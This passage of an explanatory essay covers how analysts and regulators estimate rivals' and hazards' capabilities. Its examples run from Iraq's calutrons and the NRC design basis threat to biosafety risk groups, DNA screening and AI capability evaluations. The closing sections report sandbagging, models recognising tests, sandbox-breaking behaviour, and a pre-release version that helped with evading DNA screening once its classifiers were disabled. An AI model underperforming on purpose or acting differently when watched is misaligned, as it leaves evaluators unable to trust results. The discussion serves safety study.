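Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme by using electromagnetic separation, a method that the United States had abandoned. To make a uranium bomb, a country has to separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. Western agencies mainly watched for centrifuges and the special parts they need. Iraq was working on centrifuges too, but had put much of its effort into electromagnetic separation.

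A separator of this kind, called a calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a circle. For the same charge and energy, the circle's radius is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass. The heavier atoms therefore follow a circle √(238/235) times as wide, or about 0.6 per cent wider. If the radius is one metre, the two kinds of atom land about 13 millimetres apart after half a turn, and workers can collect them separately.

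The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but turned to other methods after the war because calutrons were slow and used a great deal of electricity. Iraq had different priorities, and calutrons suited them because much of the technology was in published papers and Iraqi factories could make many of the parts without trying to buy equipment that foreign suppliers would have reported.

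In June 1991 UN inspectors photographed trucks carrying large calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme the following month. It had separated less than a kilogram of enriched uranium with calutrons, far too little for a bomb, but it had built a large industry without outsiders understanding what it was for. The analysts knew that calutrons worked but had assumed that nobody would use such an inefficient method.

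### When the rival has less than expected

Analysts can also overestimate a rival by calculating what it could build if it made every effort. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 campaign, warned of a "missile gap". In September 1961, after a year of satellite photographs, the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

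The Soviet Union might have been able to build hundreds of missiles, but its first model was cumbersome and its leaders chose to wait for better ones. Americans had treated the most the Soviet Union could build as a forecast of what it would build. In the 1960s their estimates tended to be too low instead, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter found for most of the decade's forecasts of Soviet missile numbers when he later compared them with what the Soviet Union built.

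In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It said that Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year if it obtained the fissile material abroad, but otherwise probably not until 2007 to 2009. Part of the evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more suitable for rockets. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets.

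A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost all of Iraq's supposed weapons. It found that the surprise of 1991 had led analysts to assume Iraq was hiding something, and that they accepted weak evidence for this assumption but required strong evidence to abandon it.

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance of a secret programme, and inspectors then find nothing. If inspectors would miss a real programme 20 per cent of the time, the chance of one falls to

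(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If the analyst thinks Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would miss a programme 90 per cent of the time, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability of a programme only to 47 per cent, and an ambiguous purchase of tubes can easily push it above 50 again. After 1991 it was sensible to give less weight to a lack of evidence, but giving it almost none was a mistake, because then no inspection could show that the programme had ended.

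### North Korea in 2017

At the start of 2017, American intelligence agencies told the new administration that North Korea would need about four years to build a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead, according to a later New York Times account. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile on 4 July. On 28 November it launched a larger one to a height of about 4,500 kilometres, which suggested that on a flatter path it could reach anywhere in the United States.

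North Korea's missile programme looked weak after 2016, when it tested a medium-range missile, the Musudan, eight times and nearly every test failed. But the 2017 missiles used a different engine. Many outside experts thought it came from a Soviet design, though they disagreed about whether North Korea had imported the engines or made its own. The Musudan failures were good evidence about that missile, but much weaker evidence about how soon another might work.

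American agencies were revising their estimate by July 2017, when the Washington Post reported that military intelligence expected North Korea to have a reliable nuclear missile as early as 2018, two years sooner than before. The tests did not prove that it had one, because the missile's range depended on the weight of the warhead, which outsiders did not know, and a test on such a steep path could not show whether a warhead would survive re-entry on a normal path. The US government does not appear to have published a review of this estimate, as it did for Iraq, so outsiders can't check how much the analysts relied on the Musudan failures.

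### The design basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its requirements for guards and barriers on estimates of attackers' capabilities. Its "design basis threat" describes the attackers whom the owner of a nuclear plant must be able to stop. The late-1970s version described several well-trained people with automatic weapons and hand-carried explosives, possibly with help from an employee.

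The owner of a nuclear plant does not have to prepare for an attack by an enemy state. The AEC made this rule in 1967, after an opponent of the Turkey Point plant in Florida argued that it should be protected against an attack from Cuba. The AEC replied that private companies could not be expected to defend themselves against a foreign military and that national defence was the government's job, so it did not need to show that Cuba was incapable of an attack.

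The NRC was slow to add truck bombs to its design basis threat, although one had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983. In 1989 it asked plant owners to make contingency plans but did not require permanent barriers. On 7 February 1993 a man without explosives drove a car through a gate at Three Mile Island, crashed through a door into the turbine building and hid for about four hours. Nineteen days later, terrorists set off a bomb in a van under the World Trade Center. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs, and vehicles used to carry attackers and their equipment, to the design basis threat.

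The owner then has to know how large a bomb to expect. For similar explosives and surroundings, the distance at which a blast has a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's weight. If a barrier 60 metres from a building is enough for a 500-kilogram bomb, a 4,000-kilogram bomb requires 120 metres, so an owner who underestimates the bomb's weight by a factor of eight puts the barrier at half the necessary distance. The bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 was roughly four times as large as the World Trade Center bomb, and would have needed a barrier about 1.6 times as far away.

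After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC strengthened the design basis threat by order in 2003 and in a published rule in 2007. The new version included attackers willing to die, several groups attacking at once, bombs on boats, and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the exact number of attackers and the size of the bombs secret.

In 2006 GAO reported that the NRC's staff had removed some weapons from their proposals after the nuclear industry objected. GAO said this gave the impression that the NRC had based its decisions on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against. The NRC replied that it had judged both the threat and what a private guard force could be expected to do. Both considerations are legitimate, but combining them in one document makes it hard to tell whether the NRC left out a weapon because attackers were unlikely to have it or because guards could not stop it.

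The 2007 rule also left out a deliberate airliner crash, because the NRC considered preventing one the job of the aviation authorities and the military. Since 2009 the NRC has required designers of new reactors to show that, if prevention failed and a large airliner hit the plant, either the core would stay cool or the containment would remain intact.

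## Biological risk groups and weakened laboratory organisms

The NRC tells the owners of nuclear plants which attackers to prepare for. Biologists have similar guidance about microbes, in official lists that sort bacteria, viruses and other biological agents into four risk groups. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's biomedical research, and NIH (2024) defines the groups roughly like this:

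| Risk group | Disease in people | Treatment or prevention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none in healthy adults | not needed | laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| 2 | rarely serious | often available | *Salmonella* |
| 3 | serious or fatal | may be available | tuberculosis bacterium |
| 4 | serious or fatal | not usually available | Ebola virus |

The four biosafety levels describe laboratories rather than microbes. At level 1, staff work on an open bench. At level 2, they restrict access and use a ventilated cabinet for anything that might splash or spray. A level 3 laboratory draws air inwards so it can't drift into the corridor, and staff open containers of the agent only inside a cabinet. At level 4, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into a sealed cabinet.

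The laboratory level required depends on the work as well as the organism's risk group, even though both scales run from 1 to 4. A hospital can test blood for HIV, a group 3 virus, in a level 2 laboratory, because the test gives the virus few ways to reach the staff. Growing large amounts of HIV calls for more protection.

### What a risk group claims

A risk group summarises how much an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. The first two are capabilities of the agent, but prevention and treatment depend on medicine and can change while the agent stays the same, for example when a company develops a vaccine. They also vary from place to place, because some hospitals can't get the drugs they need.

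The claims about the agent also have conditions. Group 1 is defined for healthy adults, so it leaves out children and people with weak immune systems. Under older international definitions, group 3 agents did not ordinarily spread from person to person, but lists usually put tuberculosis in group 3 even though it spreads through coughing. The American list puts anthrax in group 2 and the European list puts it in group 3, so the group number partly reflects how each set of experts weighed the evidence.

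### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. Other biologists worried that such a bacterium might escape, settle in people and spread. Berg put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone some kinds of recombinant DNA work.

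About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They had almost no data on the hazard. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using bacteria that researchers had disabled so that any that escaped would die. Biologists would then be building the capability limit themselves, whereas most capability-limit arguments rely on a limit that somebody has found or assumed.

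NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they assigned each type of experiment a level of "physical containment" and a level of "biological containment". Physical containment, from P1 to P4, meant barriers such as cabinets and airflow. Biological containment meant a weakened host, and for *E. coli* it had three levels:

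- EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, which biologists had grown since 1922 and which had lost much of its ability to live in the gut.
- EK2 was a strain that had passed laboratory tests showing that almost none of its cells could survive outside.
- EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness other researchers had confirmed in animals, including humans or other primates.

A researcher could partly trade physical containment (P) for biological containment (EK). Most experiments with primate DNA needed either P4 with an EK2 host or P3 with an EK3 host. This trade made sense if the two kinds of containment failed independently, but a careless worker could defeat both by letting a hardier strain contaminate a culture and then spilling it.

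### One in 100 million

The limit for EK2 was 1 in 100 million. Under a later edition of the rules, NIH's *Appendix I*, no more than that fraction of the organisms carrying foreign DNA may survive or pass the DNA to another organism under laboratory conditions "designed to represent the natural environment".

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama led the work on the first strain to qualify, which he named χ1776 for the U.S. bicentennial. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory, and bile killed it. To test such a strain, researchers put a known number of cells into hostile conditions, such as a liquid without those nutrients, and later spread the liquid on nutrient-rich plates to count the survivors. Curtiss's group also fed χ1776 to rats and looked for live cells in their feces. NIH certified the strain in late 1976.

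This kind of claim is unusually easy to test in bacteria. By the rule used earlier for reactor vessels, if 3 × 10⁸ cells are tested and none survive, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 cell in 10⁸ survives. A dense culture has about a billion cells per millilitre, so a third of a millilitre is enough.

But the cells in one flask are not independent. If a cell regains a lost ability early on, all its descendants inherit it, so one flask may contain thousands of survivors and the next none. Researchers therefore have to test many separate cultures.

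The limit also applies to a fraction of the cells, not their total number. A spilled litre of culture contains about 10¹² cells, and 1 in 10⁸ of those is still 10,000. Whether 10,000 weakened bacteria in a drain matter depends on what happens to them next, which a plate count cannot show. Researchers also could not test every place the bacteria might reach, such as the gut of someone taking antibiotics, which has fewer competing microbes than a healthy rat's. Testing the host bacterium alone could not show the effect of foreign DNA, which might supply something the bacterium lacked.

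### Why NIH relaxed the rules

χ1776's weakness also made it awkward to use in the laboratory, where it grew slowly and died easily. Researchers therefore had a strong incentive to show that they didn't need it.

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding DNA could not turn K-12 into a bacterium that causes epidemics. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive between hosts, settle in the gut and resist the body's defences, among other things. K-12 had lost several of these abilities, and nobody expected one added fragment of DNA to restore them all. Volunteers had swallowed large doses of K-12, and it had disappeared from their bodies within days.

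NIH scientists also tested Berg's kind of worry directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus itself. Biologists had meanwhile discovered that animal genes usually contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to work in *E. coli*.

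Critics could fairly point out that many of the people judging the evidence also wanted to do the research. In December 1978 the government added 14 members, six of them non-biologists, to the committee that advised NIH on the rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that in January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for some K-12 experiments and stopped requiring many researchers to notify it. About 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12. By 1994, the exemptions in the rules included a section on K-12 (Federal Register, 1994).

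The early limits were stricter than they needed to be. Companies have made human insulin in K-12 since the early 1980s, in far larger volumes than any laboratory culture, and nobody has traced an epidemic to it. The strict limits made some researchers' work awkward for a few years. If the limits had been too loose, the harm might have been impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall a bacterium that has started to spread. NIH relaxed the rules for a particular strain, on evidence about that strain, and did not conclude that recombinant organisms in general were harmless.

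The history of another weakened bacterium supports that caution. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died after catching a laboratory strain of plague. The strain could not take up enough iron to thrive in the body, and the US government had exempted it from the strict rules for ordinary plague. The researcher had an undiagnosed inherited condition that overloads the body with iron. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that this extra iron might have made up for the strain's weakness. If so, the limit depended on the infected person having normal iron levels.

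### Four surprises

Between 2001 and 2018, four episodes upset other assumptions behind fixed groups and levels.

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had unexpectedly made the mousepox virus much deadlier by modifying it while looking for a way to make mice infertile. The modified virus killed even some vaccinated mice. People had tended to assume that a modified virus would be about as dangerous as its parent and that a vaccine against the parent would still work. The researchers intended neither change, so asking them beforehand about the purpose of their work would not have revealed the danger.

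After the SARS epidemic of 2003, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus at work. The Singapore student had been studying a different virus and did not know his samples contained SARS. The Taipei researcher worked in a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. The Beijing infections led to nine cases, including one death, and investigators suspected that the source was virus that staff wrongly believed they had killed. Assigning an agent to a suitable laboratory protects people only if the staff know which agent they have, whether it is alive, and how to use the equipment.

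H5N1 bird flu often killed the people it infected but rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one led from Wisconsin, reported making versions that could spread between mammals. A US advisory board first asked journals to leave out the details, then in March 2012 recommended publishing the papers after the researchers had revised them. The dispute was mainly about whether the knowledge was worth the risk. The lesson for the risk groups was that the poor spread of the strains then in nature did not limit what the virus could become.

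In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had recreated horsepox, a virus that no longer seemed to exist in nature, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, whose remaining official stocks are in two guarded laboratories. Governments had relied on controlling samples to keep such viruses out of reach, but the work showed that someone with the necessary skill might not need a sample.

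### WHO drops the groups

The World Health Organization (WHO) published the fourth edition of its laboratory biosafety manual in December 2020. A WHO draft accepts that risk groups may be a logical starting point, but describes a widespread misconception that an agent's group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. The risk also depends on what people do with the agent and how competent they are. According to the Autonomous University of Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), the new edition discards both the groups and the levels.

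WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* gives the example of a sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. Under the manual, laboratories estimate how likely a procedure is to expose someone and how bad the result would be. For example, two technicians may both work with tuberculosis bacteria, a group 3 agent, but the one who grows live bacteria and shakes the tubes can breathe them in, while the one who looks at killed bacteria under a microscope can't.

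A laboratory then applies core requirements, such as training, protective clothing and safe waste handling, to all its work. It adds heightened control measures where the assessment shows they are needed, and only a small amount of work requires maximum containment. The web page introducing WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* presents this as a way to balance safety measures against the actual risk and make better use of resources. A poor country that builds a level 3 laboratory for work that doesn't need one may later be unable to pay for its ventilation.

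### Why keep simple groups?

Risk groups also have practical advantages. A small laboratory may have nobody qualified to assess every procedure, but anyone can look up an organism's risk group. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory follows a list much more easily than whether it has judged the risks well. Architects have to design a laboratory's walls and ventilation years before anyone knows every experiment it will house.

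A case-by-case assessment also makes it easier for people to reach a convenient answer. At Hamaoka, staff chose earthquake calculations that produced the result they wanted. A laboratory manager under pressure to start a project could likewise rate a procedure as low-risk, but couldn't easily move Ebola out of risk group 4.

Most of the four surprises would also have been hard for a local assessment to catch. The Singapore student would have assessed the virus he thought he had. The mousepox researchers did not expect their result, so they might have rated it unlikely in good faith. Risk groups are probably most useful for setting minimum precautions. A laboratory can start with those for the listed agent, add more for a dangerous procedure, and require a second opinion before removing any. Many national rules still use risk groups, including the NIH's.

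### High-risk research in the United States

American policy on the most dangerous research has moved in the same direction as WHO's. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for work that might make pathogens more dangerous. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on 20 July 2026 and describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. According to a page of the same title from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, the policy replaces a 2024 policy on the same kind of research.

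The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covers seven outcomes, and most of them would undo a claim that a risk group makes:

| Claim | Outcomes the policy covers |
|---|---|
| What the agent does | more harmful effects; hosts that are easier to infect |
| How it spreads | greater stability or transmissibility; different hosts |
| Whether people can prevent or treat it | weaker immunity or vaccines; resistance to treatment, or avoiding detection |
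| Whether anyone can obtain it | recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

The ban applies only if the result could also seriously harm society. Research that might produce one of the outcomes can still get federal money, but only after a new independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban.

Researchers therefore have to forecast what an experiment will do. Their work counts as having the potential if experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if the outcome is "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This test resembles the nuclear regulators' category of incredible events, but it has no numerical threshold. To deal partly with surprises like the mousepox result, the policy requires researchers to stop immediately and report within 24 hours if their work may meet the definition. The board may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations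 that a project raises no such concern.

Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own instructions, and the 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review system is working. The funding ban does not cover private research, but institutions that take federal life-sciences money must report such work. According to the policy, stopping all of it would require further legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies did not cover.

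Infectious-disease and biosafety experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but scientists may not know in advance which studies of a virus will lead to one.

### Screening orders for DNA

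After researchers synthesized horsepox, keeping dangerous viruses out of reach meant controlling synthetic DNA as well as virus samples. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The argument is then that someone without a legitimate purpose cannot get the material.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how weak this limit was for years. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. An executive order then made compliance a condition of federal funding. The May 2025 order reversed course, and ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* stated that agencies would revise or replace the 2024 framework.

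The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements. Recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

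The standards agency NIST will maintain the list of sequences and test the screening programs by trying to get past them. Like the list of attacks on smart cards, the list of sequences needs continual additions. NTI points out that NIST's work depends on available funding, and it wants Congress to have NIST also test the programs on AI-designed sequences.

The policy covers only buyers who take federal money, so a supplier whose customers take none need not screen. Screening by nine in ten suppliers would stop fewer than nine in ten attackers, because attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen. NTI wants Congress to combine this bill with a House bill and cover every supplier selling to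 American or foreign customers.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without waiting for a treaty, because they want to keep access to the US market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on rules.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, quotes experts, some of whom welcome the November policy but see gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make misuse harder, but that its length threshold leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the new requirement does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and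 human-caused epidemics.

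## Claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

Someone who wants to misuse synthetic DNA needs both the material and the skill to work with it. An AI model that could supply the skill would remove one obstacle for everyone with access to it. Developers therefore test whether new models could help people make weapons or break into computers. If a model clearly can't, its developer can use an inability argument to justify releasing it without special protection.

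*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares arguments that an AI is safe to arguments that a diamond is safe from a robber. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is a baby who can't walk yet. If he is an adult, the diamond's owner needs a different argument: that the robber is in jail (control), that he would never steal (trustworthiness), or that a reliable security manager says the diamond is safe (deference).

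### From a feared harm to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the argument for cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. **Harm scenario.** The developer names an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, the model helps a technical person with no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
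2. **Stand-in tasks.** Nobody can safely test this on a real power grid, so evaluators use puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. They set the pass mark by measuring or estimating how people at different skill levels would do.
3. **Elicitation.** The evaluators try to make the model do as well as it can.
4. **Results.** The model, or a non-expert using it, still scores below a cybersecurity apprentice.
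5. **Conclusion.** The model can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level, so this scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

The developer repeats this for other scenarios, starting with the easiest attacks. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. This inference assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI, which is only partly true. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

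Goemans and colleagues list several ways the argument could fail, which they call "defeaters". One is that a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. Another is that governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of scenarios may have gaps. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer shows that the model does not cross any of a list of red lines. The paper does not claim that this argument would be sound, even for near-term models.

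### How hard did the evaluators try?

As Clymer and colleagues point out, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. One success shows that the model has it, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave poor instructions. Failures are stronger evidence the harder the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed, just as an unbroken cipher is more trustworthy the harder people have tried to break it.

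Evaluators can rewrite the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, or add "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan, check its work and try again. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of people doing the task. Goemans and colleagues recommend continuing until careless failures disappear and further effort brings little improvement.

Clymer and colleagues call fine-tuning on human examples the gold standard, but they explain why it may still miss a capability. The model might be able to do the task by a method that isn't in the examples. There might be too few examples, the training might go wrong, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. A hostile state may also have better examples than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws.

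The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model fails a task 60 times out of 60. By the rule used for reactor vessels, its success rate is probably below 5 per cent. But if the true rate is 0.5 per cent, the model has a 74 per cent chance of failing all 60 attempts, and an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. That is enough for the attacker if each attempt takes little time and money and he can tell when one has worked.

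Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing models on easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can't solve a beginner's puzzle even with every available tool, better instructions are unlikely to enable it to attack a well-defended company.

### The record since 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction, though it had not shown that the model could do so. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological risks with ChatGPT agent. Both companies stopped relying on the inability argument once the evidence for it looked too weak, without waiting for proof that their models were dangerous. TEPCO, by contrast, had kept waiting for firmer evidence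 about tsunamis.

Anthropic later said Claude Opus 4 could not have meaningfully helped a skilled user carry out dangerous biological research, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported in September 2026. The company's worry in 2025 had been about people with only basic training, so this does not show that the precaution was unnecessary. According to the same report, Anthropic has tightened its rules on biology because its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work.

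| Date | Model | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out help for people with basic training |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Can help make known weapons; cannot replace the experts needed for new ones |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Still below the threshold for new weapons |
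| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and in AI self-improvement |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The model had reached CB-1 because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It had not reached CB-2, which would require it to do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty".

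The company came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 two months later. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

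thezvi agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but he wants to know what result would have put it above. He also disputes Anthropic's judgement that the model had not reached a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that AI was making this research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, though the estimate was for a different internal model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to both of these thresholds. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, but outsiders then find it harder to tell whether a new model would have crossed the old one.

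OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is the first model the company has released externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. For cybersecurity, OpenAI can no longer claim that the model falls below Critical, the top level of its scale, so it has to rely on safeguards.

AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

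The estimate became unreliable because the tests were too easy. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had even restricted the models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task so that it could compare them over time. It allows up to 100 million in larger exercises and thinks models would do better still with more. An inability argument needs tasks that the model fails, and AISI is now building harder ones.

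### Which precautions carry over

Smart cards are certified to resist a stated level of attack effort, and AI developers could qualify their claims in the same way. A company could say that its model doesn't help a beginner who has a month, ordinary tools and 100 million tokens for each task, rather than that it can't help a beginner. If somebody later succeeded with ten times as many tokens, everyone could see which condition had changed. For many tests, developers have not yet decided what result would be worrying. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it has no "indicative threshold" for concerning help in its simulated laboratory test.

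An expiry date also makes sense, but five years, the normal limit for a smart-card certificate, is far too long. If the longest task that models can do doubles every d months, and a dangerous task is m times as long, the margin lasts about

d × log₂ m months.

An eightfold margin is three doublings, which take 24 months at AISI's older estimate and 14 at the newer one. Five years at the newer rate would multiply the length about 7,000 times, although the trend may not last that long. This calculation applies to the best available models, and a particular model changes less after its release. Clymer and colleagues suggest approving a model for a limited "deployment window" and testing it again before extending the approval.

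Some events, such as the release of a new kind of scaffolding, should trigger a review before the expiry date. Goemans and colleagues want developers to monitor how people use a model, revise the safety case when the threat changes, and have a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They admit that harm might happen before the developer can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product.

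Anyone can download and copy an open-weight model's files, so nobody can withdraw the model after release, and its developer has to allow for future tools beforehand. In July 2026 AISI found that the open-weight model it was testing trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Withholding a closed model may therefore keep a capability from attackers for only some months.

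Developers already commonly gather separate lines of evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments, invent new computational methods, and run weeks of simulated laboratory work. OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards, and they found the model weak at combining known facts into new threats. But they were imitating an adversary with no specialist knowledge and used short, open-ended questions, so their finding is little evidence of what an expert adversary could get from the model.

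These tests have different weaknesses, which is the reason to use several. They could still fail together if the model does worse whenever it recognises a test, just as one flood can stop every pump in a basement.

The precaution from other fields that applies best to AI is having protection ready in case the capability limit fails. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model as Mythos to approved organisations and as Fable to everyone. Fable has classifiers, which are separate programs that block risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. A beginner using Fable has to get past these classifiers even if Anthropic is wrong about what the model can do.

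Evaluators can also test each layer of protection with the others switched off. The biosecurity group SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of the model, with OpenAI's classifiers disabled, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with every safeguard switched on had refused these requests throughout, so a test of the complete product would have missed the problem.

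### How a model differs from a river or a reactor vessel

Evaluators can run an AI model thousands of times, remove its safeguards, give it new tools, and repeat a failed test with better instructions. This is a large advantage over most of the older cases. Engineers cannot produce a 10,000-year flood to test a sea wall, for example. SecureBio had preliminary results for OpenAI within four days of getting access, though it had only 18 days before it delivered its final report.

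AI companies are trying to increase the capabilities whose limits the argument depends on. A steelmaker tries to keep cracks out of a reactor vessel, while an AI developer tries to make each model better at programming and biology, which are skills an attacker can also use. Models can also improve between releases. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had completed before. A test result therefore applies only to the version that evaluators tested.

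Users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Clymer and colleagues cite chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as a discovery that substantially increased what existing models could do. A model that keeps learning from its users could also learn a step of a process it was missing. In their example, a model learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out parts of a process it hadn't known.

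Unlike steel, an AI model may also behave differently when inspectors are watching. It could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Since then, models have become better at noticing tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

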